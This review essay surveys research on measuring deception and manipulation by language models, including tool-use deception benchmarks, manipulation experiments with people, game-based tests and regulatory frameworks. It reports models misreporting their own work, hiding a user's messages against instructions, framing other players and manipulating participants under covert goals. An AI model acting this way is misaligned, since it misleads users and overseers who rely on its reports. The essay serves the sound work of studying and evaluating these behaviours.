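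An experiment with Claude Opus 5 shows that adding inducements to deceive doesn't always produce more deception. With only an incentive, the model deceived in 58.7% of the tool-use cases. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and opportunity, the deception rate fell to 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combined inducements made the manipulation obvious. If so, a test with an exaggerated plot could make a model look safer than it would be when offered a modest bonus in an ordinary office.

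DecepEval covers less of social life than PRISON. It mostly tests whether agents lie about their own work, so it leaves out tactics such as framing a colleague or exploiting someone's fear. It also counts a false report as deception even if no one would believe it.

### Does manipulation carry over from one task to another?

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether the models that manipulate most in one task also tend to do so in others, as they would if manipulativeness were a stable trait. The test used six models in six environments, with 13,590 runs in total. A program calculated all the main scores from fixed rules, so they avoid the disagreements between model judges and people that affect SOTOPIA.

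In each environment the researchers varied three things:

- The **framing** of the instructions had five levels, from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation.
- The **incentive** had three levels, from none to high.
- The **difficulty** had three levels, which changed how useful manipulation was or how much resistance it met.

| Environment | What the main score counts | What affected it most |
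|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values the goods by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Moving three model jurors towards a false answer | Difficulty |
| Village Commons | Keeping tokens out of a shared pool | Framing |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer's five questions | Difficulty |
| Committee | Favouring one candidate in a private rating | Difficulty |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding messages on a topic from the user | Framing |

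In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If their true valuations are 1 and 10 and both are honest, the first agent receives 100 × 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 tokens. If it claims a valuation of 10 instead, it receives 50. The program can record this lie by comparing the stated valuation with the true one, without interpreting the conversation.

The researchers then ranked the six models in each of the first five environments, using the runs that permitted manipulation. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. For example, the model that shifted the jurors' beliefs the most in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

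Zaman and colleagues conclude that models don't have a stable tendency to manipulate. The evidence is suggestive, but six models are very few for comparing rankings. A single correlation between two environments would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none exceeded 0.55. The average of the ten pairs is more informative. It makes a strong general tendency unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

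The scores also measure different things. An agent that keeps its tokens in Village Commons may be selfish without misleading anyone, like Player A in the earlier public goods example. In Committee, the score comes from a private rating made before the discussion begins, when the agent hasn't influenced anybody yet. Debate measures how well an agent persuades and Sales measures how honest its answers are, so a model that consistently lies but argues badly would rank differently on the two.

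There is also some doubt about which models were tested. The study reports results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its technical settings list the identifiers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for them. This doesn't affect the comparison between tasks if the researchers used the same versions throughout, but the results reported under these two names need caution.

### What makes a model manipulate more

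Zaman and colleagues attribute the differences between environments to what an agent misrepresents. Difficulty mattered most in Debate, Sales and Committee, where the agent misrepresents facts. Framing and incentives mattered more in Bargaining and Village Commons, where the researchers class the manipulation as being about actions or commitments.

The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results of the first five environments, so they registered their predictions for the sixth, Inbox Triage, before running it. In Inbox Triage, an agent sorts a user's 20 messages under a prompt that encourages it to hide a topic, such as billing complaints. They predicted that framing would matter at least twice as much as difficulty, and it mattered about six times as much. Few of the other studies of harmful behaviour register predictions in advance.

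The prediction succeeded, but that doesn't fully establish the explanation. An agent that hides billing complaints deprives the user of facts, so Inbox Triage could belong with Sales. Difficulty also means different things in different tasks. In Sales, an easy product has no defects and a difficult one has several, so the effect of difficulty may partly reflect how much the seller had to lie about.

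Models handled the inbox very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing, even with permission. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 with permission, on a scale where 0 means that an agent treated the unwelcome topic like any other. It still scored 0.20 when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions. An evaluator who tested only the permissive instructions would learn that Llama could hide messages, but not that it still did so when clearly told not to.

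The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about incentives, but their tasks differ. Zaman and colleagues conclude that incentives have little effect when a prompt describes them without changing the pay-offs. In the tool-use tasks of Xu and colleagues, incentives produced the most deception in eight of nine models. Telling a seller that sales earn points mostly repeats a goal it already has, while rewarding an agent for an application with missing data gives it a new reason to invent the missing data.

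The data behind the first conclusion also contain an exception. In Committee, the incentive was only a sentence in the prompt about earning points or being judged on the result, yet it had a substantial effect. Zaman and colleagues group it with the incentives that change the pay-offs because it is tied to the committee's decision, but the agent received no actual reward. Using the same sentence in both studies' tasks would be a simple way to settle the question.

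### Scoring where the target ends up

Another approach is to record what happens to the target, regardless of the wording. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified New York where 150 "Blue" agents try to reach a destination and 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into passing billboards. Blue agents don't know who is Red. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the researchers retrained them over ten rounds.

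Blue agents rejected more than 90% of Red suggestions to go straight to a billboard, yet even in the best round, 70.7% of the agents visited one at some point. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as delayed or indirect manipulation, which a test that only counted immediate agreement would miss.

That may be right, but their measure counts every visit to a billboard, whatever caused it. A Blue agent that gets lost and wanders past one counts the same as one misled by a Red agent. Their measure of Red influence doesn't even require the conversation to come before the visit. Running the simulation again with the Red agents silent would show how many Blue agents reach billboards by themselves.

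The researchers also asked three model judges to rate 834 journeys from 1 to 5, and measured how well the judges agreed on 200 that all three had rated. Agreement was 0.648 on how directly an agent pursued its goal, but only 0.204 on how susceptible it was to manipulation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges often disagreed about whether a detour came from manipulation or an ordinary change of plan, even though they could see the agent's route and reasoning.

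## Testing whether the influence works on people

In CONSCIENTIA, the misleading agents and their targets started as copies of the same model, so a trick that works there may depend on habits that both sides share. In the Tencent study of Werewolf, the werewolves won less often when one player was a person, which hints at this problem. But people might also be easier to fool than models in some situations, because they get tired, skim long messages or want to be polite. Tests between models can't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the influence on people.

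To measure whether a model influences people, researchers can randomly assign some people to talk to it and others to a control group, ask everyone for their views before and after, and compare the changes. The control group is essential because some people change their minds whatever they read.

### Cards, a covert goal and an order to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. A participant in the US finance study went through these steps:

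1. The researchers presented the study as a trial of an investment platform. They asked the participant to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, both invented.
2. The participant either talked to Gemini for at least five turns or turned over information cards.
3. The participant divided the money again.
4. The researchers offered a talk with a financial adviser about using the same strategy for the participant's own savings, then asked whether they would stake a $1 bonus on it.
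5. At the end, the researchers explained what had been made up, and checked with a quiz that the participant understood.

There were three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** Gemini had a covert goal, such as moving people towards the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only.** Gemini had the goal without those instructions. The prompt told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
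- **Cards.** There was no model. The cards were also one-sided, with three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

The policy studies asked about issues such as police use of live facial recognition. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the health studies, participants chose between two fictitious food supplements, and could ask to consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

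Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. A belief "flipped" if it crossed 50 to the side that the model or the cards favoured. It was "strengthened" if it started at 50 or on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, if the favoured side was above 50, someone who began at 60 would have to reach 80.

### What an odds ratio says

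The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. Suppose that 20% of the control group change their minds, compared with 30% of those who talk to the model. The odds are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 in the control group and 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 with the model, so

odds ratio = (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 1.71.

The odds ratio of 1.71 means that people were 1.5 times as likely to change their minds, not 1.71 times. The gap between these two figures grows as the outcome becomes more common, so the table shows the percentage of people whose belief flipped, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

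| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The health ranking depends on the cards the model was compared against. When told to manipulate, Gemini flipped a larger share of people in health than in public policy, but the health cards also worked unusually well. The researchers suggest this may be because the cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Against less persuasive cards, the same model would have had a higher odds ratio.

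Actions changed less than beliefs. In the policy studies, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the model told to manipulate them, compared with 12.1% after reading cards. That difference could be due to chance, as could the small rise in people paying for a supplement. In finance, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 62%. But the measure seems to count anyone who backed their own final strategy, whichever fund it favoured, so part of the increase may reflect greater confidence about investing in general.

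Results also differed by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. But the topics also differed (Indians discussed farm subsidies, while Britons discussed high-speed rail), and the country comparisons pool all the conditions, including the cards. The differences are a good reason to repeat a trial in each country, but they don't show that one country's people are easier for a model to manipulate.

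### More manipulation, about the same success

In the policy conversations, a model judge checked replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning a group of outsiders. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal, so some manipulation appears without a request for it.

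The instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, yet the share of people who flipped rose only from 46% to 49%. Neither that share nor any other policy outcome differed significantly between the two conditions. As with the bank's assistant, measuring only propensity or only efficacy would have been misleading.

The finding is firm only for public policy, however, because the researchers didn't count cues in the other two subjects, where the instruction to manipulate sometimes helped. In health, it raised the share of people who flipped from 41% to 55%. In finance, it didn't significantly change how many people flipped, but it raised the share who strengthened their belief from 42% to 49%.

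Even the health result may not be due to manipulation. In the health conversations, participants rated the model given only a covert goal as less knowledgeable than the one told to manipulate (2.8 versus 3.3 out of 5), and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it dull to talk to about medical topics. The instruction to manipulate may have worked partly by making the conversation livelier. Adding a group that talks to a model openly arguing for one side with accurate evidence could settle this.

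People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned others or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little. The counts of these cues are also rough, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set weighted towards borderline ones.

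Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations in which another model played the participant, with a set level of expertise and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. That is likely, but they could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when nobody would read the output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. The conditions ranked in the same order as they did with real people, so simulations are useful for an inexpensive first comparison of prompts, but not for estimating how often a model will manipulate its users.

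### Changing minds with facts

A high success rate may also come from rational persuasion, which relies on facts and reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than only telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

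A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, so some of Gemini's advantage over the cards in its trial may have come simply from holding a conversation.

One version of GPT-4o made more factual claims when told to use information, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. To find out whether falsehoods persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive, which they take as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have shown whether falsehoods help.

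*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared models with skilled debaters. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who had 18,978 conversations and weren't told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far people's views moved towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

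| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

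These models led largely because of volume, which none of the eight manipulative cues covers. It is harder to say whether such persuasion is rational. People can examine evidence only if they have time and some way to check it, and the participants appeared largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

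Checking every claim wouldn't fully separate persuasion with facts from manipulation either, because a model can mislead people with true statements, as Irene did in the bakery scene. A trial would have to record how much people's views changed, whether the claims were true, and what people believed about the things that mattered to their decision.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a conversation could change what people do. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This is strong evidence that a model can persuade people to give away small sums, but giving to a real charity isn't harmful. The same skill might raise money for a fake charity, or people might be more careful when the charity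 is unfamiliar.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, most of the influence had gone. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about political opinions that people form slowly, but less so about votes or bank transfers, which people may later regret but can't take back.

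### Arguments that people had anyway

Trials put people into conversations they wouldn't otherwise have had. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that persuade them. For each discussion, a model reads the post and two replies, only one of which earned a delta, and has to pick the more persuasive one. It also predicts the belief, emotion and intention that the poster will express in answer to each reply, choosing from four options.

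The largest Qwen3.5 model tested did best, picking the successful reply 76% of the time. Always picking the longer reply would have been right 65.5% of the time. To reduce the effect of length, the researchers removed 33 discussions in which the successful reply was about five or more times as long as the other. Picking the longer reply would have been right in all 33, so it would have been right in 98 of the remaining 167 (59%). The model was right in 71% of those 167, which suggests that it used something besides length.

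The comparison with people is too small to mean much. Only three took part, each judging 20 pairs, and they scored 40%, 65% and 75%. Emotions were the hardest to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 83% of beliefs and 59% of emotions. Even people who could read the poster's answer agreed less about the emotion it expressed than about the belief.

PerSo is useful because it draws on cases where people outside a laboratory publicly said that a particular argument had changed their minds on a subject they had chosen. But the model only has to recognise a good reply, not write one, as in the Werewolf questions taken from *Panda Kill*. The posters had also asked to be challenged, which few victims of manipulation do. And PerSo doesn't distinguish between replies that changed someone's mind with a false statistic and those that used a true one. If each reply were labelled for honesty, the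 same data could test whether models can identify which dishonest arguments work.

### Small stakes and short conversations

Researchers can't inflict real harm, so the trials use small sums. In Gemini's trial, an American could give up at most a few dollars. Ethical limits also restrict how aggressively researchers can instruct a model that talks to real people, while a criminal could ignore those limits.

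The conversations were also short. In the 2026 experiments, those about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes and were between strangers. By contrast, someone running a romance fraud may spend months building trust before asking for money. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they didn't test, along with highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

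These limits could bias a trial's results in either direction. People may be easily persuaded when choosing between two invented funds because they have no settled view and little to lose, so a trial could overstate how well a model would influence decisions about their real savings. But a few minutes of text give a model little chance to learn someone's weaknesses, so a trial could understate what it would achieve over months. The size of the effect in a trial therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe or how much damage it would do.

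### What games can still measure

Games let researchers study conduct that they couldn't allow in a trial with people. A model can frame an innocent player, betray a longtime ally or talk another agent into the death room in Four Bridges without harming a real person. Researchers can also give the model the most aggressive instructions, so games are better suited than trials to finding the upper limit of what it can do.

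Researchers can replay a game of Mafia with and without a particular speech, but they can't make a person unhear an argument. A trial has to compare different people, so it can estimate an average effect but can't show whether a particular sentence changed a particular participant's mind.

Games are also good for studying manipulation in groups. In Werewolf, two liars can support each other's story, and a player can turn the majority against somebody who is telling the truth. The trials described here put one person in a conversation with one persuader, and Akbulut and colleagues say that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. A trial could put several people in a room with several models, but each group would count as only one result, so the trial would need far more participants.

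Sometimes the target of the influence is itself a language model, as when a company's AI purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's AI agent. A false claim about a rival offer then has to fool a model, so a bargaining game between models tests this situation more directly than a trial with people would.

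## Why the tests favour positive abilities, and how far they still do

The objection that Wu and colleagues at Fudan raised in June 2025 could mean that harmful behaviour doesn't occur in tests of social intelligence, that it occurs but isn't scored separately, or that the scores are evidence only about how models play with each other.

Harmful behaviour does occur in these tests. It had already appeared in Werewolf, and models have since betrayed partners in the prisoner's dilemma, sent other agents into the death room in Four Bridges and reported failed downloads as successful. It is still almost absent where designers gave every player the same goal, as in the cooking game, or filtered out the worst scenes, as in Social Arena.

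Most general tests of social intelligence don't score harmful behaviour separately. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compare Social Arena with 14 earlier tests of role-playing, theory of mind and social intelligence. Their table has columns for role-playing, seven kinds of mental state and "contextually appropriate" behaviour, but none for deception or manipulation. The closest column, non-literal communication, covers understanding other people's sarcasm, politeness and deception, and they don't credit any of the 14 tests with covering it.

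The missing column shows what the researchers thought worth comparing, but the tests may measure more than that. For example, the judge in SOTOPIA, one of the 14 tests, deducts points for broken rules. The table also leaves out hidden-role games, where the claim is now largely out of date. He et al. list eight earlier game-based tests, six of which include a hidden-role game. In three of those six, models play both the majority and the secret minority, though they face only simple bots in AvalonBench and only GPT-4 in MAgIC. Their own test, SocialGym, rates the deceiving side separately in six games.

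Other researchers measure harmful conduct without calling it social intelligence. Besides MACHIAVELLI, Akbulut and colleagues list BeHonest, which tests for dishonesty, and DarkBench, which covers sycophancy and tactics for keeping users. DeceptionBench examines models' reasoning in healthcare, economic and social settings, and OpenDeception uses simulations with several agents. PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses to help with unethical persuasion, and how outside pressure affects its answer.

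Most of the scores are still evidence only about play among models. The main exceptions come from DecepEval, where no game rules permit the agent to lie, and from trials with people.

| Test | What it reports about harmful conduct | Whose reaction it records |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA | Deductions for broken rules and leaked secrets | Mostly other models |
| Social Arena | No separate score | Nobody's |
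| SocialEval | Success in 20 stories with a harmful goal | Characters', as the screenwriter decided |
| SocialGym | A rating for the deceiving side | Other models |
| M3-Bench | Signs of deception, as warnings | Other models |
| PRISON | Share of sentences with a harmful trait | Other models, in some scenes |
| DecepEval | Share of tasks with deception | Nobody's |
| The Gemini trial | Manipulative cues, and changes in beliefs and actions | People |

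Even tests that score harm often score it differently from positive abilities. Researchers usually measure collaboration as a skill, by how well a model does it, and deception as a fault, by whether the model does it at all. On most harm benchmarks, a model that lies often and badly will look worse than one that lies rarely and skilfully. This part of the objection has held up best, because there are now many tests of whether a model will deceive but far fewer of how well it can.

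### Definitions that include approval

Researchers rarely explain why they left something out of a test, so most explanations for the imbalance are inferences from what they wrote and built.

The tests may favour positive abilities because their designers define social intelligence in a way that rules out harm. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba define it partly as the ability to produce "contextually appropriate behaviors". Irene's lie about the lease is hardly appropriate, however well she tells it, so it counts against her under this definition. Chen and colleagues describe social intelligence as something that helps people build trust, resolve conflicts and collaborate.

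Psychologists have often used the idea of social intelligence more neutrally. Chen and colleagues trace their definition to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 described it as understanding and managing other people, and acting wisely towards them. Swindlers also manage people, so that part of the definition covers harmful abilities. "Wisely" is more ambiguous, since it can mean effectively or ethically.

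In 1988, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a book about the idea that primates evolved much of their intelligence to deal with one another, partly by deceiving and exploiting their rivals.

Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham (1999) made a similar point about children when they questioned the belief that bullies lack social skills. They gave 193 children aged seven to ten stories like the one about Anna's keys and asked what the characters thought and felt. The ringleaders scored higher than the victims, the children who defended the victims, and the children who helped with the bullying. A child who scored well on a test of understanding other people could therefore still be a bully.

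Kaj Björkqvist, Karin Österman and Ari Kaukiainen (2000) found that young people with more social intelligence tended to use more indirect aggression, such as spreading rumours, but were also more likely to settle conflicts peacefully. When they statistically removed the effect of empathy, the link with aggression grew stronger and the link with peaceful solutions weaker.

Models may not resemble schoolchildren, but these studies show why it is a mistake to classify theory of mind as a positive ability. In the Werewolf example, Player 4 needed it to frame the Seer, who also needed it to convince the other players.

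Definitions of social intelligence explain how researchers score harm better than they explain why tests leave it out. Chen and colleagues describe social intelligence in positive terms, yet they commissioned stories in which characters have harmful goals. They derived these goals from a neutral scheme that describes how strongly a character pursues its own interests and other people's, with three levels for each. This gives nine combinations, but they dropped two, chitchat and withdrawal.

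Their list of abilities also favours positive ones. They took 32 skills from a psychological inventory with five groups: social engagement, cooperation, self-management, emotional resilience and innovation. None of the groups covers deceiving or manipulating people. A model that recognises the best line for luring someone into a bad deal can get credit for it only under a positive label, such as persuasive skill.

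### What the tests are for

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba mention counselling, companionship and tutoring as uses for socially intelligent models. A company that makes such products will want to know whether a model notices that someone is upset and responds well, so a test designed for these uses will naturally focus on understanding and support.

They do give reasons for their filter. They rejected scenes that would be inappropriate or distressing to show participants, and they worry that unsafe scenes could do damage if other researchers used them to train or test models. The concern for participants is a good reason, since paid raters had to read every scene.

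The intended uses are a much weaker reason to leave out manipulation. A companionship chatbot talks to people who may be lonely and come to trust it, so its maker should check whether it makes them feel guilty for logging off. DarkBench covers such tactics, but Social Arena doesn't score them.

A more practical reason is the shortage of suitable scripts, which limited Chen and colleagues to 20 harmful stories. PRISON's crime films show that stories about harm are not scarce, but a film usually has one ending and a branching script needs several.

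Harm is also hard to score, which is probably just as important, although these researchers don't give it as a reason. A program can count the tokens in a common pot, but scoring Irene's remark about the landlord takes a judge. Model judges are unreliable at this kind of task, and human judges are expensive. A researcher with no particular view about harm could therefore build a test of collaboration simply because it was easier.

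### The fear of training better liars

Xie and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that "a benchmark designed to diagnose deception could be repurposed to optimize it". They treat deception as a warning sign, and they publish only overall patterns, leaving out the deceptive strategies of particular models.

He and colleagues warn instead that people could misuse the skills that help a model win, including concealment and persuasion, if those skills carried over to conversations outside the games. They don't discuss the danger of using game results as a training target, and even suggest that developers could use them as rewards.

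That suggestion needs more caution than they give it. A werewolf wins partly by hiding what it is, so rewarding a model for winning as a werewolf would reward concealment. One of their experiments shows how quickly a model can improve even without training. GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolf against itself, read the records and wrote a strategy guide. With the guide in its prompt, it won 67% of 60 games as the werewolves against villagers who had no guide, compared with 37% when it played without the guide.

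The same method made little difference in Spyfall and Resistance, and rewriting the guide after further games didn't help either. The guide may also have improved the werewolves' teamwork more than their lying, but a developer who only wanted more wins wouldn't need to know which skill had improved.

This result supports the fear, but it also shows that withholding a deception score offers little protection. The model needed only the records of its games and their results, which any game can supply. Scoring a positive ability can also train deception. If a judge rewards Irene for selling the bakery and misses her lie, a model trained on the judge's scores may learn to lie.

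It is hard to tell how far fear of misuse explains the imbalance. Xie et al. and He et al. both express concern about misuse, yet both included deception in their tests. Researchers who decided against such tests because of this fear would not have published an ethics statement saying so.

### Models that choose the friendly line

A low score for harmful abilities may also reflect a model's tendency to be polite more than its abilities. Chen and colleagues labelled every line in their branching scripts as positive, neutral or negative. They then looked at stories with a single successful ending that people reached and models didn't. Where the models' choices differed from people's, the models more often picked the positive line, although it led to failure. They showed a similar preference across the full set of stories.

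Their results for different kinds of story suggest where this preference matters most. The table gives success rates in Chinese, with the best of the 19 models for each kind of story.

| Main character's goal | People | Best model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help or work with others | 64.9% | 54.3% | 10.6 |
| To compete | 55.0% | 32.5% | 22.5 |
| Harmful: "induction" | 65.0% | 27.5% | 37.5 |
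| Harmful: "conflict" | 37.5% | 32.1% | 5.4 |

The models' weakness in harmful stories is almost entirely in those about "induction", where the main character apparently has to lead someone into something against their interests. In stories about open conflict, the best model did nearly as well as people. The English results show the same pattern, although there are only ten stories of each kind. Models also did badly in stories about competition, so they may avoid tough behaviour in general, whether or not the goal is to do harm.

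Chen and colleagues' evidence could reflect reluctance or a simpler failure, in which the model wrongly predicts that the friendly line will work. A researcher could separate the two by telling the model in advance where each line leads. If it still chose the friendly line and lost, that would indicate reluctance, whereas switching would indicate that it had misjudged the situation.

The Gemini trial gives clearer evidence that a model can score low on an ability it has. The model used manipulative cues far more often when told to than when given only a covert goal, so a tester who used only the covert goal would have underestimated what it could do.

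Models' reluctance to do harm mainly explains why they get low scores for it, not why so few tests measure it. Reluctance could indirectly limit the number of tests, because a test that most models refuse to take seriously won't rank them reliably. But it doesn't always get in the way, since every model in PRISON readily played a criminal.

### One benchmark in three categories

The literatures on social abilities and safety are partly separate, and this affects the objection that tests favour positive abilities. MACHIAVELLI consists of text-adventure games, so it would seem to be a social simulation. But Wu and colleagues at Fudan discuss it under "ethical threats", among tests of moral judgement, and then complain in their next paragraph that work on games and stories concentrates on positive abilities. Moving the tests of harm to another category makes the remaining tests look positive.

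Other researchers classify MACHIAVELLI differently. Akbulut and colleagues list it among single-turn tests related to manipulation, while Xie and colleagues list it among general platforms for testing models with games. All three descriptions are defensible, but a reader who follows only one could easily miss the other work.

Reference lists also suggest a divide between research on social intelligence and research on deception and manipulation. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba cite 58 works, none of them a deception benchmark. Akbulut and colleagues review tests of manipulation and deception without discussing well-known tests of social intelligence, such as SOTOPIA. Xie and colleagues, however, draw on both literatures.

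The divide may be as much a result of the imbalance as a cause of it, since researchers who don't intend to measure deception have little reason to cite those who do. A few reference lists aren't enough to settle this, but counting citations between the two groups over several years could show whether papers on social intelligence began testing harmful abilities after they began citing safety research.

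### What regulators and developers ask for

Since 2025, regulators and some developers have created a demand for tests of manipulation. The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also work out how each risk could arise in the real world.

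In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. At this level of ability, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company was concerned about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants.

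In this case demand and testing are directly linked. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their trial as the method behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card, the document released with the model.

Google DeepMind's rules on manipulation are still less developed than its rules on other dangers. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, lists manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That version also added lower thresholds, which can catch significant risks before they become severe. These cover the weapons threats and risks from misalignment and automated AI research, but not manipulation. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) had called its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

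OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion as a risk, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures may be sensible, but they give a developer less reason to measure a model's persuasive ability before release.

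The new demand is mainly for tests of severe harm. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns large-scale misuse, so a model that misled one buyer about one lease would fall far below it. The AI Act's ban on manipulative practices also requires significant harm, actual or likely. Since no experiment can ethically cause such harm, Akbulut and colleagues also count attempts at manipulation, which testers can reliably observe before release. They add that small harms to individuals could amount to a large harm to society.

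These rules are too recent to explain why tests from 2023 and 2024 favoured positive abilities. They may help to explain why so many studies of deception and manipulation date from 2026, although MACHIAVELLI shows that some researchers were studying harmful behaviour before the rules existed. The rules could also push the two literatures further apart, because a developer can satisfy them with a specialised test of manipulation without changing its general test of social intelligence.

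### Should general benchmarks leave harmful ability out?

There is a reasonable case for testing mainly positive abilities. Developers compete on leaderboards, so ranking models on deception would give them a reason to make their models better at it. Swindlers could also use the ranking to choose a model. Mixing harmful and useful skills makes an overall score hard to interpret, as M3-Bench shows. Specialist teams can instead test dangerous abilities in private, with safeguards that a public benchmark lacks.

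These are good arguments against including deceptive skill in an overall score or a public ranking, but they don't justify leaving it unmeasured. Suppose a company is choosing a model for a companionship app (the figures here are invented). It has a general score out of 10 for each model and could also measure how often each one misleads a user in 50 conversations.

| Model | General score | Misleads when told to | Misleads without being told to |
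|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| B | 8.2 | 20 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The company would choose B if it looked only at the general score, but A is safer for this app because B misleads users nine times as often as A when nobody has asked it to. A regulator worried about fraud would be more concerned about A, because a criminal could get it to lie by asking.

Testers should publish how often a model misleads people unprompted, next to its general score. If developers try to lower that figure, most ways of doing so will make their models more honest. They could also lower it by teaching a model to mislead people in ways the judge misses, so testers would need to keep some scenes secret and regularly check the judge's ratings against people's.

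A score for how well a model deceives when told to is closer to a red-teaming result. Testers could publish the method and share the detailed results only with the developer, regulators and independent evaluators. This would keep the most useful information away from swindlers but would also make the results harder for other researchers to check.
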